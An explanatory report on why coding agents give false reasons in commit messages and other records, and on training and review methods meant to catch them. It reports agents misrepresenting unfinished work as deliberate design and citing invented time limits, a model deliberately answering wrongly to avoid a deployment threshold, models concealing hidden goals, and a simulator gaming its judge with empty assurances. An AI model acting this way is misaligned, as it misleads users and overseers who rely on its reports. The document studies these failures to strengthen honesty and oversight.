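A language model starts as a base model that only predicts text, and developers then train it to act as an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found early evidence that training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

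Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias makes the assistant more sycophantic. In their idealised version of the training, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

base probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a model starts out naming the user's theory in 20% of its commit messages, and that naming it always earns one extra point. With β = 1.4, the odds rise by a factor of exp(1.4), or about 4, so the model ends up naming the theory half the time. If naming it cost a point instead, the share would fall to about 6%.

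To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. So ratings often push toward the truth, and the harm is concentrated in a large minority of cases. These were trivia questions, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement for commit messages.

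Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. A coding tool that learned from its users' approval would fit this description. For example, the same user who suspects a race condition reads and approves the record "Fix race condition in checkout".

Ratings probably don't fully explain sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from every available stage of training. Base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did, apparently even those trained only to imitate example answers. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held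 ones. If that carries over to coding sessions, a user who keeps insisting on a race condition might get the agent to agree even when the log clearly shows otherwise.

### Rewards for finished work

Coding agents also learn from rewards for completing tasks, and those rewards often depend on automated tests. The checkout tests pass whether or not the commit message gives the right reason for the change, so they don't reward the agent for getting it right. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that current rewards may favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because honest self-reporting is harder to measure. The paper offers this as one explanation for the rising share of inaccurate self-reports among the complaints it studied. This remains a hypothesis, because the study was based on conversations, without access to the agents' training.

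Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar view in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt describes agents that try to appear successful ("apparent-success-seeking") and attributes this to poor training rewards for tasks that are hard to check. The examples come from one person's unusually long and difficult projects, and the models are no longer current. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

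In some of the examples, agents gave false reasons for leaving work unfinished. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and in its report it presented this as a design choice: "All sync versions remain for backward compatibility." In other sessions, agents blamed time constraints that didn't exist.

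The agents seem to have made up these reasons without prompting from the user. Like the "convention" that Mythos 5 cited for its missing ages, the reasons make a fault look deliberate. Rewards for apparent success could therefore fill a project's history with false reasons even if every user were neutral. In the checkout example, such rewards would have little effect on which cause the agent names, since the job looks equally finished either way.

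Greenblatt found that when agents were asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said immediately that they hadn't. They could evidently work this out from their own sessions, but they had left it out of their reports.

### What each explanation predicts

Training is one possible source of a false reason, but the agent might also be confabulating, anchoring on whatever the request mentioned, or following what it took to be an instruction about wording.

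The text of a record isn't enough to tell which kind of sycophancy produced it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the model's text was 57.8% accurate, although the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly. For most researchers, changing the user's message is a more practical test because it doesn't require access to that internal activity.

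| Explanation | If the user prefers a different cause | A further change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agreement | The record follows the user | The user rejects a theory, and the record drops it |
| Rewards for looking finished | The record stays the same if both causes suit a finished job | One cause implies that work remains, and the record avoids it |
| Confabulation | The record follows the user mainly where the log leaves a gap | New test results settle the cause, and the record reports it |
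| Anchoring on the request | The record follows the wording of the request | The user mentions a theory only to reject it, and the record still names it |
| Instruction-following | The record follows the user | The user asks for the cause the tests support, and the record gives it |

Four of the five explanations predict some shift, so the basic experiment can't distinguish between them. A useful addition would be a user who writes, "My colleague said race condition, but I'm sure it isn't that." A model that had learned to agree would avoid naming a race, but an anchored one might still name it because the words are in the request. Several of these influences could also act together.

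Researchers could test the role of training directly by running the fixed-log experiment on an open model at every stage, as Yao and colleagues did with ordinary questions. If the shift were small after the model learned from examples and large after it learned from ratings, the ratings would be the likely cause.

### A second report that rewards only honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make the kind of admissions that Greenblatt got by asking. After the model answers, OpenAI uses a system message to ask it for a separate report, called a confession. The report lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

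During training, a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. The usual judge scores the main answer for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness, without considering the confession. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep any reward it got for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty can be the better policy even when both judges are easy to fool. Take a programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. A model that maximises its reward will use the trick. Suppose that a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, but that the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time, because the model can simply point to the trick. With one point for each success, the expected rewards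 are

trick and deny: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

trick and confess: 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

The two rewards have to be separate. If the model lost its task reward by confessing, the second line would be 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, and denial would earn a higher total reward.

OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with the required number, such as "(12)", whatever their true length. The judge got worse at spotting violations as training went on. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's violations.

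Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of the cases where it misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, adds that the model confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations, which implies that it confessed less than half the time in the other.

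The same summary breaks down the results of five tests of whether models hallucinate, or make up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of answers and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of answers, it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened, which is roughly one in five of the answers without one. These rates are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%. In a project's history, that many false confessions would cast doubt on a lot of correct diagnoses.

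According to OpenAI, confessions usually failed because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore won't do much about honest mistakes. An agent that misread the checkout log and believed the race condition was real would presumably repeat that claim in its confession.

The training may also have improved thoroughness more than honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. The main change was that the model more often stated plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, where earlier it had been unsure. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer but don't seem to have given it much reason to lie in the confession. A user who wants to hear "race condition" might give it one.

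### Confessions about reasons

A confession addresses a false reason only if the model treats giving accurate reasons as one of its goals. After the checkout session, an agent might list "stop the failures" and "commit the change" as its goals and correctly report that it had done both, without mentioning the cause it named. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer developers' questions honestly without revealing what they didn't know to ask about. Developers could reduce this risk with a standing instruction that commit messages must give the cause the tests support. A false reason would then break a rule, and confessions are designed to report broken rules.

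One of OpenAI's tests shows that a confession can admit an act but omit the reason for it. The model knew it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found that in most of the apparent failures the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid crossing the threshold. They call these cases borderline, which is fair if the aim is to catch misbehaviour, but a reader couldn't learn from these confessions why the model gave wrong answers.

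Barak and colleagues also tried giving confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In some tests the monitor had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which is close to judging whether the user's theory influenced a record. The monitor often did worse on these tests with the confession than with the model's step-by-step reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. The researchers point out that confessions were meant to report wrongdoing, and a model may not classify taking a hint as wrong.

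### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler method and got admissions even when the model was under direct pressure to lie. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions they wrote. The assistant answers correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

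The test was very different from the training. The model had to complete long tasks for a user while pursuing a second goal that its system prompt told it to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the original model never admitted it. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it almost never claimed a hidden goal when it had none. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0 to 0.98.

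Getting the model to state the goal was harder. The researchers divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. Across four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, and the original model revealed none.

In one of two follow-up experiments, the researchers put the wrong answers in the conversation but trained the model only on the admissions, and most of the benefit disappeared. The model apparently had to learn to admit mistakes that it would make itself, so a company training an agent to correct its commit messages should probably use false messages that the agent wrote.

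The other experiment used very difficult questions on which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer, and so seemed to believe it. Training the model to correctly call that answer false did little to make it honest elsewhere. It worked much better to train the model to call the answer true, as it apparently believed. This is a problem for training on causes that experts have worked out. If an agent misreads the checkout log and really believes in the race condition, rewarding it for writing "slow payment service" could teach it the right answer without making it more honest.

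Fine-tuning didn't reduce how often the model completed its hidden goals. By analogy, a coding agent might still write "Fix race condition in checkout" and admit the problem only when asked, which wouldn't help a developer reading the commit a year later. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with the user's; it did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. A coding agent trained this way might therefore be more likely to break a project's rule about accurate commit messages when the user wants something else.

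It is also uncertain whether the method teaches a model to report its reasons accurately. A model can reveal a hidden goal by repeating what it read in the prompt, but it needs some insight into its own workings to say whether a user's theory influenced it. Li and colleagues also questioned the fine-tuned model about sessions that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It still detected most of the hidden goals, which suggests that much of its skill comes from reading the transcript.

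Researchers could check such answers against the fixed-log experiment. The agent would write its record and then say whether the user's theory had affected the stated cause. If it said yes as often for logs where every user got the same cause as for logs where the cause varied with the user's theory, its answers would not help identify which records the theory had affected.

### Scoring the report apart from the work

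Confessions add another report and leave the original unchanged. Yang and colleagues would instead score the agent's ordinary report, separately from the task. The overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports in their comparison, described earlier, should all get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting.

In one real session, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but it had missed one button. An accurate correction lists the places that have the tooltip and flags the button that doesn't. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would over-hedge, because the user would no longer learn about the work that succeeded.

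In the checkout example, the reader needs to know the original failure rate, that the run with the longer timeout was clean, and that the lock made no difference. Suppose a record loses a point for each false claim and can gain one for each of these findings.

| Commit message | Task | Penalty for false claims only | Penalty plus credit for findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix race condition in checkout" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
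| "Change timeout, which may or may not help" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The accurate message | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the penalty alone, the vague message scores as well as the accurate one. Giving credit for findings makes the accurate message score higher, but someone has to list the findings in advance. Otherwise, the agent could earn points by padding the message with true but useless facts.

This proposal addresses an agent's stated reasons more directly than confessions do, because it counts an unsupported cause as a false claim. But it works only where the log can show whether a claim is true. If a decision record gives three sound arguments for a database and leaves out that the user likes it, every claim would pass. Yang and colleagues haven't tested the proposal in training, and they say it is still unknown whether such feedback would make reports more accurate without slowing the work. They suggest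 comparing agents trained with and without the feedback on the same tasks, which would also test the hypothesis about completion rewards.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model trained against a judge may learn to produce what the judge rates highly instead of what is accurate. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to simulate the software an agent works with by predicting the output of a given command. A judge model rated each prediction on five qualities, and the simulator learned to raise its score without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

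In response, the team had a program check the predictions for some of the data against a fixed rule. Where part of the output had a definite right answer, the judge checked it for an exact match, so praise there earned nothing. The software also removed the simulator's reasoning, which could have contained more praise, before passing the predicted output to the judge.

The fixed rules carried little weight. The judge's ratings and the rule check each had a maximum of 25 points, and the team combined them 9 to 1 in favor of the judge. If the combined score was a weighted average, failing the rule check lowered it by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. An assurance that failed the check but misled the judge into raising all five ratings by one point would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, for a net gain of 2.

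Yang and colleagues cite tests in which fixed persuasive texts with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4, although more structured attacks did succeed. A coding agent can write something more convincing than empty praise because it can surround a false cause with true details. For example, "Fix race condition in checkout, confirmed by 200 clean test runs" cites a real result that supports a different cause. A program could check the number 200 against the log, but recognizing that the result doesn't confirm a race requires understanding the experiment.

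Training against a good detector carries the same risk. FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims, which is a modest problem for a team that uses it to review finished reports. If agents trained against it, the kinds of false claim it misses would earn the most reward and could become more common. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector in this way. To find out whether the agents' records had really improved, developers would need a different check that the agents had never trained against.

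### A penalty for reason shift

None of these methods directly rewards an agent for giving every user the same account of the same evidence. Shapira and colleagues come close with a proposal to subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, where naming the user's theory earned an extra point, a one-point penalty would cancel the advantage. The model would still name the theory in 20% of its messages, as it did before the training, because the penalty is the smallest change that stops ratings from making the model more sycophantic.

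Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but they did not train a model with this one. To use it, a trainer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a text endorses a view only through emphasis or omission. The trainer must also know that the user's belief is false.

A penalty based on the fixed-log experiment would avoid the second requirement. During training, the agent would write records of the same finished work for two users with opposite theories, and the reward would be

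reward = accuracy − λ × shift,

where shift is 1 if the two records state different causes and 0 if they don't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For accuracy, let a correct cause earn 1, a wrong cause −1 and no cause 0, averaged over the two records. With λ = 1, four possible agents would score as follows on the checkout session:

| Cause given to the user who suspects a race | Cause given to the user who blames the payment service | Accuracy | Shift | Reward |
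|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Payment service | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Race condition | Payment service | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Race condition | Race condition | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the trainer doesn't know the true cause, it can't fill in the accuracy column. The flattering agent still loses a point, but the other three score zero, including the one that wrongly tells everybody the cause was a race condition. An agent could most easily avoid the penalty by never giving a reason.

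The penalty shouldn't apply to the purpose of a change, which the user decides. The training would also need examples in which the user supports an opinion with a server log, so that the agent still learns to respond to evidence.

Trainers can plant bugs so that they know the right cause of the technical failure in every session. For example, they could put a short timeout in one copy of a program and a race condition in another, then let the agent investigate. Planted bugs may be simpler than real ones, though.

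The reason for a choice is harder to establish, since the log may not contain it. Repeated runs could at least show whether the user's preference mattered. Suppose an agent picks one database in 30 of 100 runs when the user has no preference, and in 90 of 100 when the user likes that database. If the preference never led the agent to reject the database, about 60 of those 90 choices depended on the preference. In most of those 90 runs, a decision record that cited only performance would omit a reason that changed the choice.

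Nobody could tell which 60 they were, but a trainer could reward the agent for mentioning the preference in all 90 records. This would take hundreds of runs for each decision. The agent might also learn to credit the user's preference every time, so the training would have to include decisions that the preference didn't affect.

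## How records can be kept and reviewed so that false reasons are caught

Few software teams can retrain their agents, but any team can decide what its agents must record and who checks it. Several recent designs aim to make records easier to check, and researchers have tested some of them, though apparently never on reasons that an agent adopted to please its user. The designs also have to work for reviewers who are short of time.

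### How developers review agents' work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

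Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without a human comment had risen about fourfold. The company didn't have to revert changes more often, which is reassuring about the code. A false reason wouldn't affect the revert rate, though, because the code it describes can still work.

In the open-source AI projects examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human review declined as signs of automation increased. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the AI takes its explanation from the pull request's description, the reviewer will read the same reason twice, such as "race condition", and may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

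Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they check agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. When it finished, they tended to treat its plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and rationales, and they trusted the agent more when the technology was new to them. One developer would compare the agent's summary with its earlier reasoning and conclude that "it did the right thing based on what it said", although the agent had written both.

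Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so these habits may not be typical. They are reasonable ways to save time, and the tests catch broken code. But "Fix race condition in checkout" could pass all these checks if the agent had planned to fix a race condition.

### Reviewers who share the user's belief

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers notice a false reason that they already believe. The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In its three studies, each with 12 participants, people checked the work of an agent that browses the web.

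In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another said they double-checked when the agent took a different path than they would have. People who check this way compare the agent's work with their own expectations. A reviewer who also suspects a race condition would expect the agent to find one, so the false message would give them no reason to look further.

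Better presentation helped only to a limited extent. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed, so the presentation may not explain the whole gap. In the third study, an interface based on the list helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

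Members of the focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues insisted that people remain accountable for decisions even when AI drafts the records. This should help against reasons that an agent invents, but less when the mistaken reason came from whoever approves the record, because they will recognize their own theory and approve it.

A test result that contradicts the agent's explanation may be the best way to get a reviewer who already believes it to reconsider. A reviewer who accepts that a race condition caused the failures may never think to question it, but would probably pause at "the lock made no difference (15 failures in 200 runs)". A good design should therefore show that result even to reviewers who aren't looking for it.

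### Claims that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent claims something works or is finished, it should name the file or revision concerned, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the log entry that supports it and anything still unverified. This is meant to expose claims that go further than their evidence.

In one real session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. In the proposed form, the agent would report the 19-millisecond result, mention the stand-in, and list startup in the real program as unchecked. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older revision. Naming the checked revision next to the claim would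 have made the mismatch visible.

A link to the log isn't enough to support a stated cause, because an agent could cite the clean test runs as evidence of a race condition. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for checks that distinguish between candidate causes. In the checkout case, the run with only the lock was such a check. If the team required such a check for every stated cause, the agent would have to cite the lock's failure or leave a visible gap in the record.

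These records take longer to write and read, and somebody has to follow the links. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether the format changes readers' decisions, but tracing a claim to its source has exposed at least one invented requirement. The system built by da Silva and Gama drafted a decision record for an online game and added that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned those numbers in the meeting. The researchers traced them to a decision record from an unrelated project, which the system had looked up for background.

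### Summaries taken from the log

An agent that writes its own report can leave out evidence that doesn't fit its account. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program with fixed rules select the evidence instead. The program would sort the steps in the log into categories such as searches, edits, reverted edits and test runs, and produce a short summary for reviewers to read beside the diff. Each item would cite the steps it came from, and a second check would confirm that those steps exist and contain the quoted text. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation, to keep it separate from observed facts.

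One proposed rule requires a list of the edits the agent discarded and the tests that followed them. The reviewer would then see the lock and its 15 failures even if the agent had left them out of its commit message. Another rule requires the record to show which tests ran after the last edit and whether the agent wrote them, because an agent can easily pass a test it wrote itself.

The program is less useful for finding out why the agent made a change. It would quote the reasoning the agent wrote before each edit it kept, so if the agent had written "this should fix the race" before raising the timeout, the summary would repeat that false reason. A long investigation might also contain dozens of discarded edits, and a reader could overlook the lock among them. The rules take little computing power to run, but the team would have to remove passwords and internal addresses before posting a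 summary publicly.

Estes and colleagues haven't tested the design with reviewers yet. They plan to compare the summary with the diff alone and with the raw log, and to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. Including correct changes with false reasons would also be useful.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, in which models read an agent's log and flag decisions that the user should check, with the supporting evidence. Before the models read the log, a program groups each request with the actions and replies that followed. In one test, on 100 SWE-chat sessions, the models saw the log only up to the user's feedback and had to identify the decision that the feedback was about.

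The grouping improved this score for seven of eight models, but the best score was only 0.518 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the earlier studies based on users' objections, the test would tend to miss false reasons that users liked.

### Unstated assumptions and forgotten premises

Some reasons never reach the record because the agent doesn't mention that it made a choice. If a user asks for a login system, the agent has to decide how to store passwords, and the user may not find out if it picks an insecure method. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists such choices alongside the generated code. Each entry includes the reason for the choice, the realistic alternatives and the lines of code affected. If the user changes a choice, the tool rewrites only those lines.

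Wu tested the tool on 180 short programming tasks, using a reference list of 676 assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 of 0.816 when it only had to find a choice of the right kind, and 0.662 when it had to describe the same choice as the list. GPT-4o wrote the list, and people verified only 109 of its entries.

Neither score covers the recorded reasons. Wu presents the list as part of writing the code, but in the published procedure a model names the choices after reading the finished code. That model could therefore invent a good argument for a choice afterwards, like the models that explained other people's design decisions in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The definition of an assumption also excludes anything the user stated in the request. The tool might flag the 10-second value as an unstated choice, but it wouldn't check whether the user was right about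 the race condition.

Checking the list could take a lot of time. The test programs averaged 10.7 lines and 3.8 assumptions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request in April 2026 was 61 lines. At the same rate, a pull request of that length would have about 22 assumptions to confirm.

Sandulu and colleagues address a later stage, when a team reverses an old decision and needs to know what else depended on it. A model is given a decision record and a list of earlier decisions, and identifies which of them the recorded decision depends on, including any the record doesn't mention. They collected 1,060 records from 36 projects and tested models on 60 of the records. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the models in their original plan, reached an F1 of 0.756, compared with 0.466 for a method that matched words. Of 11 earlier decisions whose titles shared few words with the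 record, the model found about eight and word matching found none.

Teams can run this model themselves, so the main drawback is the time spent on wrong suggestions, which are about one in three of those it makes. It is unclear how often teams would need it. The researchers found only two or three decisions still in force that rested on a reversed one, but they searched for unlinked cases in fewer than half of the reversals.

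Premise recovery can limit the damage from a false reason, but it doesn't test whether the reason is true. Suppose the shop later decides to process orders one at a time because of the supposed race condition. If someone discovers that the real cause was a slow payment service, the team will want to find and reconsider that decision. Premise recovery could help only if somebody had put the race condition diagnosis in a decision record, because those are the records it compares.

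### Early reasons, second writers and source labels

The three designs in this part are proposals that follow from the problem. None appears to have been tested on the reasons coding agents give in their records.

An agent could write down its reason before the user reacts to the work, and the software around it could save that text with a timestamp and block later edits. If the user then insisted that a race condition was the cause, and the final record gave a different reason from the first, a reviewer could compare the two versions and check whether new test results justified the change or the user had only insisted on it.

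This wouldn't help much in the checkout case, where the user gave the theory at the start. The agent could write its predictions earlier, before each test, such as "If this is a race, the lock should end most of the failures." After 15 failures in 200 runs, it would have to contradict its own prediction to blame a race. This adds a sentence or two per test. Work by Sethi and colleagues gives the approach some indirect support, since their models gave far fewer dishonest answers when the models first had to state whether a tool had worked.

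A second model could write its own diagnosis from the log and the diff, without seeing the user's opinions. The software would also have to hide the first agent's plans and explanations, since they might repeat the user's theory. If the two diagnoses named different causes, a person would check the log. In the invented experiment described earlier, the user's theory added 36 false records per hundred. If the second model were as accurate as the agent that was given no theory, the two diagnoses would differ in at least 36 of the 100 sessions.

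The second writer could still learn the user's theory, for instance from a branch called "fix-checkout-race". If the first agent had tried only locks, the second writer would have no other tests to consider. Two copies of one model may also misread a log in the same way. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement means little if both tend to make the same mistake. The team would also have to pay for a second model to read the whole log.

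A writer who sees only the log may also miss the user's legitimate purpose. Suppose the user asked for 10 seconds because the contract gives the payment company that long to reply. The contract doesn't appear in the test output, so that writer might conclude that the agent chose 10 seconds to stop the failures. A later developer could find that 5 seconds also stops them, shorten the timeout and cut off payments that are still on time. A filter that removed every user message to keep out opinions would also delete any evidence the user had reported from the live site.

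The record could combine the two sources. The software would copy the user's purpose and observations verbatim, and the second writer would add only the diagnosis. If the log contained no reason for a choice, the second writer would leave the reason blank. Someone would still have to separate the user's observations from the user's opinions, and an opinion copied as an observation could bias the second writer too.

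Source labels would mark each reason as given by the user, inferred by the agent or shown by a test. The agent would have to link each "given by the user" label to a saved message from the user and each "shown by a test" label to a test in the log. A program could check that the linked message or test exists. In the case of the sixteen unanswered questions, the agent would have had no answers to link to.

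The labels would also make it harder for an agent to present the user's suggestion as its own hypothesis, as some did in *XYEval*. An agent could get around the checks by labelling the user's theory "inferred by the agent". To counter this, a program could search the user's earlier messages for the same cause and flag any match. Labels add only a few words per reason, so they probably require the least extra work of the three proposals.

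A team could go further and let only people write the field that records a change's purpose. One participant in the focus group described a similar arrangement for architectural rules, which the team's agents can read but aren't allowed to edit.

### The checkout record with its sources

With labels and evidence, the record of the checkout fix could look like this (the step numbers are invented):

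| Entry | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: stop the intermittent checkout failures | Given by the user | First message |
| Suspected cause: a race condition | Given by the user | First message; the lock result below counts against it |
| A lock on the order update made no difference: 14 of 200 runs failed without it, 15 of 200 with it | Shown by a test | Steps 12 and 21; lock removed at step 24 |
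| With a 10-second timeout and no lock, 0 of 200 runs failed | Shown by a test | Step 31, on the committed version |
| Likely cause: the payment service sometimes takes more than 2 seconds to reply | Inferred by the agent | The two test results above |
| Choice of 10 seconds | Inferred by the agent | No other value tried |
| Not checked: actual reply times, behaviour on the live site | | |

The agent labels the likely cause as an inference because it never measured how long the payment service took to reply. The lock result comes directly below the user's theory, so a reviewer who believes in the race condition will probably see that result. To write "Fix race condition" in this format, the agent would have to attribute the theory to the user or present it as its own inference despite the failed lock.

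### How much checking is realistic

This record is far longer than a one-line commit message, and a team that required one for every change would soon stop reading them. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which people who constantly have to confirm an agent's actions start approving them without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie banners. The focus group agreed that the amount of human checking should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change.

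Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. Reviewers who follow this advice might give the checkout message little attention because the fix works and changes only one line, even though its false reason could cause problems later. A team could reserve the full record for changes that someone might undo or build on because of the stated reason, such as an odd-looking timeout or a choice of database. For routine changes, programs could check the links and list the discarded edits, and a person would step in only when something didn't match.
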